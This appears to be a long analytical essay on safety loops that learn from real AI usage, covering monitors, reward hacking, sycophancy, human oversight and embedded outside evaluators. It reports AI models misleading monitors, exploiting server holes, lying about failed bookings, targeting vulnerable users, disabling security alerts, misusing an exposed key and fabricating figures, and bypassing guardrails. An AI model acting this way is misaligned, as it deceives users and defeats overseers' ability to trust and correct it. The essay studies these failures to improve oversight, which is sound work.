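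Monitoring can also fail because a model's reasoning misleads the monitor. Anthropic tried new monitors that read this reasoning after the event, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced them that the model was in a simulation and so was doing no real harm.

A quick fix can also remove the pressure to find a lasting repair. If a prompt change halves the number of complaints, the failure may drop down the ranking even though it still occurs. The developer could prevent this by giving each temporary fix an expiry date, when someone has to renew or replace it.

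### When a fast repair makes things worse

Regression testing usually finds nothing dramatic, but skipping it to save time can cause more failures than the repair removes. Suppose a developer rushes out a repair to stop a model from promising later work it can't do, without testing whether the model still offers later work it can do. The repair eliminates 110 false promises per 100,000 responses. But 2,000 of every 100,000 responses concern tasks that the assistant can schedule, and the repaired model says it can't do one in ten of them. That adds 200 failures per 100,000 responses, nearly twice as many as the repair removed.

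A hasty repair can also treat the wrong cause. When OpenAI rebuilt the Artifactory server in July, it closed the holes it knew about, but this could not remove the agents' tendency to look for holes. Some of the agents that built a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI found that training had rewarded such behaviour, which probably made the agents more likely to think of using Artifactory this way.

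A fast investigation can miss part of the cause, as Anthropic's first one did. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It suggested that a prompt explaining which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

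The later experiments suggest that one prompt might not have been enough for every model. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Early disclosure let the affected organisations start securing their systems, but choosing a repair may require a fuller diagnosis than issuing a warning does.

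Speed is therefore safest for actions that the developer can easily reverse. Pausing a test because of a false alarm loses some hours of research, but retraining a model because of a false diagnosis may change its behaviour for everyone, and later versions may inherit the change. A developer could reasonably pause within an hour and then take weeks over the repair, as long as the pause or another temporary measure protects people in the meantime.

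### Harms that take months to appear

Some harms develop too slowly for a fast loop to measure. A person may come to rely on an assistant for company over several months, lose a skill they no longer practise, or follow financial advice that goes wrong a year later. A developer might repair such a failure in an afternoon but would still need months to learn whether the repair had helped.

More users can't shorten the wait for a harm that takes months to develop. Suppose 2% of users become unhealthily dependent on an assistant after three months, and the developer wants to know whether a repair has cut that to 1.5%. The developer would need about 10,800 users with the repair and 10,800 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular service has that many users within minutes, but the developer would still have to follow them for three months.

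Frequent releases make the cause of a slowly developing failure harder to identify. If a developer released a version every five hours, a user could encounter up to 432 versions in 90 days. If that user then turned out to be dependent on the assistant, the developer couldn't tell which versions had contributed. It could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for comparison, but those users would remain exposed to a failure the developer already believes is harmful. It would also have to link each person's conversations over several months, which is much more intrusive than counting patterns in separate samples.

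A developer can act sooner by measuring a suspected cause of the harm, such as how often the assistant encourages people to depend on it. An AI judge can count such replies within a day of a release. But the count is useful only if those replies lead to dependence, and the developer can learn that only by following some users for long enough to find out.

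## What goes wrong when the loop optimises aggregate measures?

A developer that can't wait months for a harm to appear has to rely on a quicker measure, such as an AI judge's count of replies that encourage dependence. The count may be a good guide until research agents start choosing fixes because they lower it. After that, the count can fall without users being any better off. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

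A usage-fed loop is prone to the problem because agents can test hundreds of repairs against the same aggregate measure, and privacy protections keep people from reading most of the conversations it summarises.

### How a measure loses its value

The simplest cause is luck. Suppose an agent tries 150 repairs whose true quality has a standard deviation of two points, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of three points. The best score will be about 9.5 points above the average, but the repair with that score will typically be only 2.9 points better than average. With 20 repairs, the figures would be 6.7 and 2.1. Trying 150 repairs instead of 20 does find a better one, but about 70% of the extra gain in the score is luck.

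Training can also push a model's behaviour outside the range where anyone has checked the measure. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Much of the training used a reward model, which predicts the replies people will find most engaging. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tested version 12 on live users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had moved the model outside the range where the reward model's predictions were reliable.

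A model can also learn to avoid detection. If training rewards a model whenever a judge finds no fault, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may misbehave in ways the judge doesn't recognise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes two kinds of sycophancy. Some models show agreement in their wording, with phrases such as "you're right that", while others build arguments that fit the user's beliefs and leave out contrary evidence. A judge that reacts mostly to wording would reward a model for switching from the obvious kind to the subtle one.

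Suppose a judge detects 10 failures per 100,000 responses and misses another 2.5. After a repair, it detects 2. But the model has stopped only four of the eight failures that disappeared from the count. It still produces the other four, but now in a form the judge can't recognise.

| Failures per 100,000 responses | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 10 | 2 |
| Undetected | 2.5 | 6.5 |
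| Total | 12.5 | 8.5 |

The measured failure rate falls by 80%, but the true rate falls by only 32%. The judge catches 80% of failures before the repair and 24% afterwards. A developer that corrected for missed failures using the old catch rate would estimate that 2.5 failures remained, less than a third of the real number. Developers need to check a judge's accuracy again after a repair, using responses from the repaired model.

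Finally, a measure can improve because different conversations enter the data. Cursor's Composer improved its measure this way when it learned to make broken tool calls on hard tasks, because the training pipeline discarded those examples. A measure can also improve because users leave. Meta calculates depth of engagement only among people who use the product during the test. Suppose 50 users send two messages a day and 50 send 20, for an average of 11. If a new model drives away half of the light users, the average rises to 14, even though nobody sends more messages. Meta also measures how many people engage at all, which would reveal the loss.

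This mistake could be easier to make in a safety loop, because people who have had a bad experience may leave, move to temporary chats or stop sharing their data. Any of these would lower the number of failures the developer counts.

### Models trained to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns directly from users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on the answers with especially good or bad ratings, had the new version rated, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

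The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, when users asked it to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see, it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for those plans. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when users asked whether they should try something harmful.

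In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark were no different from the original model's. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger this behaviour, and an average over all users would mostly reflect the 98% who received appropriate advice.

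Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. They added safety examples to the training data, in some runs until these made up 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the model had behaved badly. This often reduced harm, but in the booking setting the model learned to avoid bad ratings in a way that was harder to detect. It stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

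The models' private reasoning was not a dependable check either. When Williams and colleagues had models reason before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said.

These experiments used simulated users, so they show that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would do so in a commercial product. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were also unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

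### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months later, OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together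 they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations found no serious problem, and users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how groups respond to different versions, seemed to like it. But none of the tests that could affect the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but the company hadn't made their work part of the release process.

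Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the update had good test results and OpenAI chose to release it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Employees described a clearer warning to the New York Times than OpenAI does in its own account. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the Khaleej Times republication of the newspaper's report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the team discussed the problem outside the formal testing process.

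The report also cites four employees who said that people who tried the update were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at the company.

OpenAI watched the update for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

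The A/B test failed because people can approve of a reply that is bad for them, not because of bad luck or a faulty judge. It probably measured users' approval fairly accurately, so a larger test would have given OpenAI more confidence in the same misleading result.

### What developers did next

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

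OpenAI then trained against sycophancy directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early tests with live users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

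The live result is encouraging because the improvement was at least as large as in the fixed test. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the judge that measured live conversations was independent of the one that supplied the reward. If both missed the same subtle forms of agreement, the real improvement would be smaller than the measured one.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a further update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It said in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI built its new tests of emotional reliance and mental health around cases its existing models handled poorly, and warned that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

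Some users still preferred the old behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that people objected to OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated could be about 100,000 people. Most of these remaining users had probably chosen GPT-4o because they liked it, so they would have rated it highly in a survey, whatever effect it had on them.

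Other developers also had trouble using users' reactions as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "Love" reactions. People often gave these to friendly farewells, so the model started to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reward, and to 2.8% with a large one. Only the version with the large weight said goodbye repetitively, and the researchers found that trying different weights effectively limited the problem.

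Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. Nie and colleagues found them too noisy to be the main reward and relied mostly on the preferences of trained annotators. They built models to predict five kinds of reaction, but eventually used only two to select training examples: whether the user would continue within 10 minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They consider it an open question how to use such reactions well in reinforcement learning.

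*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise the model for it. For example, if a model earned more immediate approval but people started abandoning its work later, the two predictions would move in opposite directions. This makes some kinds of exploitation easier to diagnose, but it can't detect a harm that none of the chosen behaviours reflects.

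### When the average improves and one group suffers

An overall improvement can hide a serious deterioration for a small group. For example, a repair could reduce failures overall from 10 to 6 per 100,000 responses while raising them from 10 to 25 per 100,000 in a language that accounts for 5% of responses.

| Group | Share of responses | Failures per 100,000 before | Failures per 100,000 after |
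|---|---|---|---|
| The affected language | 5% | 10 | 25 |
| All other languages | 95% | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone | 100% | 10 | 6 |

The affected group now suffers about 21% of all failures, up from 5%. A developer that looked only at the overall rate would release this repair, and an agent choosing repairs by that rate would prefer it to one that reduced failures to seven for everyone.

The group's small size also makes the harm harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the overall fall, a developer would need about 784,000 responses from each model. A random sample of that size would contain 39,200 responses in the affected language, with about four failures before the repair and ten after it, both below a minimum cluster size of 25. To have the same chance of detecting the rise within the group, the developer would need about 122,000 responses in that language from each model, or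 2.4 million if it sampled all languages at random.

Sampling more heavily from small groups makes the check practical. But an AI judge may be less accurate in some languages, so the developer also needs speakers of those languages to check its labels. Meta's Hindi problem shows how a faulty measure can harm one group. Its model sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English or added translations they hadn't requested. Nie and colleagues found that the reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi messages. They collected extra preference data to correct the bias and added examples of the failure to the chat model's training. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. They don't say whether Meta's overall measures hid the problem, but an average dominated by other languages easily could have.

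Reporting results by user group helps only if the developer chooses relevant groups. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the vulnerable 2% of users differed from the rest in how easily a chatbot could influence them, so a report by language would not have revealed them. To report on that group, a developer would have to infer from private conversations who was vulnerable, which is intrusive. Dividing users in many ways also produces false alarms, just as testing many hypotheses does.

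A sensible compromise is to choose a few groups in advance, such as major languages and conversations about health or relationships, and require every repair to pass in each. Agents could then search for other affected groups, as long as the developer confirms any finding on new data.

### Which remedies help?

A judge that is not used in training can reveal failures that the training judge no longer recognises. In the earlier example, the training judge's count fell by 80%. If a second judge recognised 80% of the failures that the training judge detects and half of those it misses, its count would fall by 48%, from 9.25 to 4.85 per 100,000. That still overstates the true improvement of 32%, but the developer could see from the disagreement between the judges that something was wrong.

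A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Meta used one kind of preference model for reinforcement learning and another for evaluation, but it built both from Llama 3.1 70B and trained them on the same preference data, so they may well share blind spots. In version 12, the main warning came from the difference between two sets of conversations. Nie and colleagues now treat such differences as a reason for concern and try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. The next three versions improved engagement again. Three releases are too few to show that 65% is the right limit, but it makes sense to investigate a suspiciously high score.

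Replacing tests regularly also helps because measures go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained a preference model on data up to late September 2024. It predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy in the September batch but only 57.2% in October's, where guessing would give 50%. After they added the October data, accuracy on that batch rose to 72.1%. A loop still using September's measure in October would have had a much weaker signal to guide it.

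However, new tests make progress hard to track. If a model fails 8% of the old test and its successor fails 5% of the new one, the new test may be easier. The developer can solve this by running both models on both tests.

A held-out test also loses its independence once someone uses it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used the benchmarks they had hidden from their agents to pick which of the leading methods to test further, so only Petri, which they had not used for that choice, remained an independent test.

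New tests can still miss the failures that matter, and rotating tests doesn't help if none of them includes the situation in which a model fails. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as serious as that in its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. It had never tested a model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added such a test, along with a held-out test of the biased reasoning the models showed. But it says building evaluations that represent real use is an open research problem.

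Randomised rollouts address the problem of changing users. Meta typically gives a new version to a random 10% of users, keeps another 10% on the current version and compares the two groups for seven days. Because assignment is random, a change in who is using the product that week affects both groups alike. But if people leave because of the new version, the developer has to keep counting them or the groups will no longer be comparable.

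The GPT-4o episode shows the limits of this remedy. A rollout can show that an update made more people approve, but not that approval is a good measure of what is best for them. A seven-day test will also miss harms that develop over months.

Having people read conversations works best for problems that affect many replies. A few dozen conversations might be enough to notice that a model has become too flattering, and OpenAI's expert testers did notice a change. Rare failures are easier to miss. If 8.5 of every 100,000 responses contain a failure, someone who reads 2,000 at random has about an 84% chance of finding none. Reviewers should therefore also read conversations similar to those used in training, where Williams and colleagues expect the targeted behaviour to appear.

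More than one person should read each conversation. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, training on cases where annotators agreed left its accuracy at 59.0%. When they tested it only on cases where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. A single reader's judgements can be too inconsistent to reveal a real change. But a developer shouldn't discard every case on which readers disagree, because those cases are likely to include subtle manipulation.

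### Using a measure to search without rewarding it

One reply is that a loop can use aggregate measures to decide what to investigate without rewarding a model for improving them. Sheahan uses worsening mood this way. If the model is never rewarded for cheering people up, that signal can't teach it to flatter them. Even a quite inaccurate measure can be useful for search, because someone will examine the conversations it finds before anyone changes the model.

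This separation fails if the developer uses the same measure to choose between repairs. If an agent trains 20 models without rewarding users' mood, then keeps the one whose users seem happiest, it is still selecting for whatever makes users happy, including flattery. Using approval ratings to decide on a release has a similar effect, even if the ratings aren't used in training.

A search measure can also distort the loop without any such choice, because agents will mostly repair the failures they find. Suppose half of an assistant's failures upset users, the search finds only those, and each round of repairs removes half of them. After three rounds, the developer will find 87.5% fewer failures, but the total will have fallen by only 44%, and nearly nine in ten of the remaining failures will be ones that don't upset users. The measure will have become much less informative even though the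 model hasn't learned to hide anything, which is another reason to search random samples too.

A developer could keep the separation by assigning different measures to different purposes and limiting what the agents learn from each.

| Purpose | Possible measures | What the agents see |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Changes in mood, clusters, judges' reviews of random samples | All results that privacy rules allow |
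| Developing repairs | Tests the agents write, scores from a training judge | Every score |
| Judging repairs | A separate judge, human readers, live rates for each group | Whether the repair passed |

Agents can exploit even a pass-or-fail result, because an agent that submits enough useless repairs will eventually get one through by luck. The developer therefore has to limit the number of attempts or use new conversations to retest any repair that passes.

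This separation will also weaken over time. When the final check finds a failure, the developer will want the agents to work on it and will need to tell them what the check found. The agents can then tailor their next repair to that check. OpenAI had good reason to turn a measure of sycophancy into a training reward after the GPT-4o update, but it then needed a different measure to find out whether the training had worked. A developer will have to keep building new checks for as long as it runs such a loop.

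## Who oversees the loop, and what must a person decide?

Somebody has to choose the checks that a repair must pass and decide what to do when the checks disagree. An agent could make most of these decisions, but it would then be setting the standards for its own work. A developer could instead have a person approve each decision, let software approve them while people audit a sample, or ask someone outside the company to review them. Having a person approve every decision would use up much of the time that agents save, though it may look safest.

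### A loop with people at two points

*No Second Run*, an account of how SII and Xinxu AI trained a model with agents' help, describes one way to divide the work. The team first trained two pilot models and had agents look for odd patterns in their answers to greetings and common questions. When given only the word "deepseek", one pilot model produced what looked like a secret access key, then repeated a block of configuration text until it reached its length limit. The agents wrote detectors for such patterns and ran them on all 1,053 subsets of the training data.

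People then decided which suspect subsets to investigate first. The agents traced those subsets back through the processing stages, found that the team had not properly cleaned some configuration files, and proposed a fix. People decided whether to apply it. Rejected proposals went back for revision, and the team retested the model after applying approved ones.

Together with a similar loop for infrastructure, this one helped the team resolve five problems in about a month. The team says such problems can take months without a system like this, but that estimate comes from experience, not a controlled comparison. Two human decisions per problem take very little time at roughly one problem a week, but they would take much more in a loop that found ten problems a day.

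The team also had an easier job than the overseers of a loop fed by real usage would have. It studied its own models' outputs, not customers' conversations, so it didn't have to decide whose data the agents could query. The faults were also easy to agree on, such as a model answering a request for a dinner recommendation with a multiple-choice question it had made up.

### Six decisions and their cost in time

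The table suggests how a developer might divide the decisions in a usage-fed loop. The delays are rough estimates.

| Decision | Software approves, people audit | A person approves | Outsiders review | Delay when a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data may agents query? | Standard questions within the privacy budget | New kinds of question | The query rules, once a year | Hours |
| What counts as a failure? | Nothing | Every definition | Contested definitions | Days to weeks |
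| Which failure comes first? | The ranking | The weights and the top of the list | Failures that stay unrepaired | 1 to 3 days |
| Which repair do agents train? | Experiments on models that nobody else uses | New reward signals | Seldom worth the wait | Hours |
| What does the developer release? | Nothing | Every release | Major new models | About 2 days |
| When does the loop stop? | Any pause | Every restart | Restarts after a serious incident | None for a pause |

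Software can approve most queries because it can calculate whether a question would exceed the privacy budget. If an agent asked 300 questions a day, a person who spent four minutes on each would need 20 hours to read them. But software can't determine whether the developer should ask a question at all. To find out why an assistant fails people in crisis, an agent may need to ask about suicide, and some users would object to that even if the answer exposed nobody. A person could approve each new kind of question once, then audit a sample of the questions that follow.

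The definition of a failure deserves the most time, because an AI judge will apply it to millions of conversations. Suppose an assistant agrees to speak as a user's dead mother. A bereavement counsellor might call this harmful, the user might find it comforting, and the developer's product team might notice that such users return every day. More data won't settle the disagreement. Consulting outside specialists could take weeks, but the developer would do this only once per definition and could use a temporary fix in the meantime.

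People have to choose the severity weights, and software can then calculate the priority ranking. Someone should also look regularly at the failures that never reach the top.

The choice of repair is the safest decision for developers to leave to agents, because a bad experiment on an isolated model wastes computing time but doesn't harm users. Chen and colleagues had a monitor approve or reject each method before training. However, a person should approve any new reward signal that draws on users' reactions, because a plausible reward can do considerable damage, as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update showed.

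The case for human approval is strongest at release, partly because the evidence will often conflict. A repair might halve the assistant's false promises but make it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Someone has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra refusals and be accountable for that decision. An employee on call could approve a change to the standing instructions within an hour, since the developer can reverse it just as quickly.

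Outside review is too slow to precede every release. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, roughly two months after the report. These dates don't show how long the reviews took, but a developer that ships a repair every week couldn't wait two months each time. Outsiders could review major models before release and examine a sample of past repairs to check the release process.

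Pausing the loop should need less approval than any other decision. Any employee or monitor could pause it, but only a person could restart it. OpenAI says it already uses signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. The agents also should not have access to the controls. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts.

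A developer should also set stopping conditions before the loop starts, because a team under pressure to ship can easily find a reason to run another round. For example, the developer could pause all retraining if human readers and the AI judge disagree on more than a fifth of a monthly sample.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Audits of random samples find common mistakes much more easily than rare ones. Suppose software approves 2,000 decisions a month, 20 of them are wrong, and people audit 5%. The auditors would find one mistake on average, but would have about a 36% chance of finding none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to audit about 14%, or 280 decisions. At ten minutes each, that is about 47 hours of work.

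If only two of the 2,000 were wrong, they would have to audit about 78%. So a developer can't rely on random audits to catch a rare decision that could do great harm, and needs to send such decisions to a person from the start.

The person may not catch it either. Someone who has approved 200 sound proposals in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. A developer could test reviewers by slipping in proposals with known faults. If they caught 12 out of 20, they missed 40%, though with so few tests the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds.

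Adequate care may require slower work. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in 2026, argues that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and time-consuming planning. He says that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. If he is right, reviewers will need more time, and some will also need training in fields where people have long had to approve risky changes.

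### Models that judge their own family

Developers increasingly use their own models to check their own models' work. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews tens of millions of interactions by OpenAI's internal coding agents. Sheahan used OpenAI's reasoning models to diagnose ChatGPT's failures, and Chen and colleagues used the same Claude model as both research agent and monitor.

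Developers have good reasons to use their own models to judge usage data. People can't read tens of millions of interactions, the developer's newest model is often the best judge it has, and using it keeps the data inside the company. But if training has made a whole family of models sound too confident, a judge from that family may not flag overconfidence as a fault.

A judge from another company would probably make different mistakes, but a developer could hardly send its users' conversations to a competitor. It could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. That model may be less capable, so it would be more useful for checking a sample of the original judge's decisions than for replacing that judge. Where permission allows, people could then read the cases on which the two judges disagree. They would also need to read some on which the judges agree, because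 both can be wrong.

Outsiders can help by attacking the monitor. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee found several more in Anthropic's systems in a separate three-week exercise. Such testing takes little work compared with reading the monitors' output, and it can reveal kinds of misconduct that never appear in that output.

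### Which failures does a developer report?

A developer has an interest in what its loop counts as a failure. It will want to repair failures that drive users away, but may have less reason to repair those that bring users back, as flattery may do. It can favour itself without concealing anything, by defining flattery narrowly or by reporting the average for all conversations when the problem mainly affects lonely people.

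OpenAI's recent disclosures show how hard it is for outsiders to interpret a selective account. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered the roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki.

OpenAI announced its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September. According to Rai, when an employee flags a case, it goes through one of several review tracks, depending on its complexity. Future reports will cover unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight, and failures of existing safeguards. When a serious incident involves another organisation, security, legal and responsible-disclosure requirements take priority. OpenAI also wants companies to eventually have a way to share serious incidents with the US government.

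OpenAI published six examples at the same time. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in its task summaries to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model found an exposed access key, used it without permission, and then made up the figures it still couldn't obtain. The company warned that these examples don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

Other counts are much higher. Axios reported, according to Mother Jones, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of the results were not public, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from the incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

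The three numbers can't show what share of incidents OpenAI disclosed, because they count different things and one covers two companies. OpenAI could make its reports easier to interpret by publishing the total in each category and its rule for choosing which cases to describe.

The framework would also leave out much of what a usage-fed loop finds. False promises and flattery don't clearly belong in any of the categories Rai lists, even though they may affect far more people than an agent's misuse of an access key. A developer could report those patterns separately, giving the prevalence of each, the judge's error rate, and any change in the definition. If it narrowed a definition, it could report the rate under both versions for a year, so that readers could tell whether a lower rate came from a better model or from the narrower definition.

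### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. By late November, the two companies had made quite different arrangements.

Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

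On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR that gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the part of a risk report about chemical and biological weapons, and it is in a lower tier whose members need approval to publish.

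OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its terms, which are narrower than those NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports for METR at Anthropic.

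| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of past training and test runs |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and no results on internal-only models may appear |
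| Response to limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Transluce can report refused requests and their effect on its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, and its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the wiki posts, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

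OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right based on the published terms. Transluce plans to start in early December and hopes to agree on broader access for a second assessment in 2027, so OpenAI may still get closer to Altman's pledge.

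A review's scope matters because even a good reviewer can miss problems when examining the wrong material. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, including its one-week limit. Researchers later found the wiki posts, which the agents had been writing for weeks.

Access also doesn't reduce the amount reviewers have to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Still, a small team can produce a critical finding. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support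 its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The restriction on customer data matters most for a usage-fed loop. METR could inspect the research agents, their code and their repairs, but couldn't read the conversations behind the failure counts. This protects users, but it also means METR has to trust the developer's account of the failures that started the loop.

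Outsiders could check much of that account without reading anyone's conversations. They could write the questions and receive only aggregate answers, as the researchers in Anthropic's pilot did. They could also write 200 artificial conversations, put a known failure in half of them, and count how many of the failures and how many of the harmless conversations the developer's judge flagged. The developer shouldn't know which conversations were planted until it has returned the results.

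### What users agreed to

Human oversight can mean that strangers read private conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. Internal documents showed that one aim of the work was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Much of it therefore served the same purpose as a safety loop.

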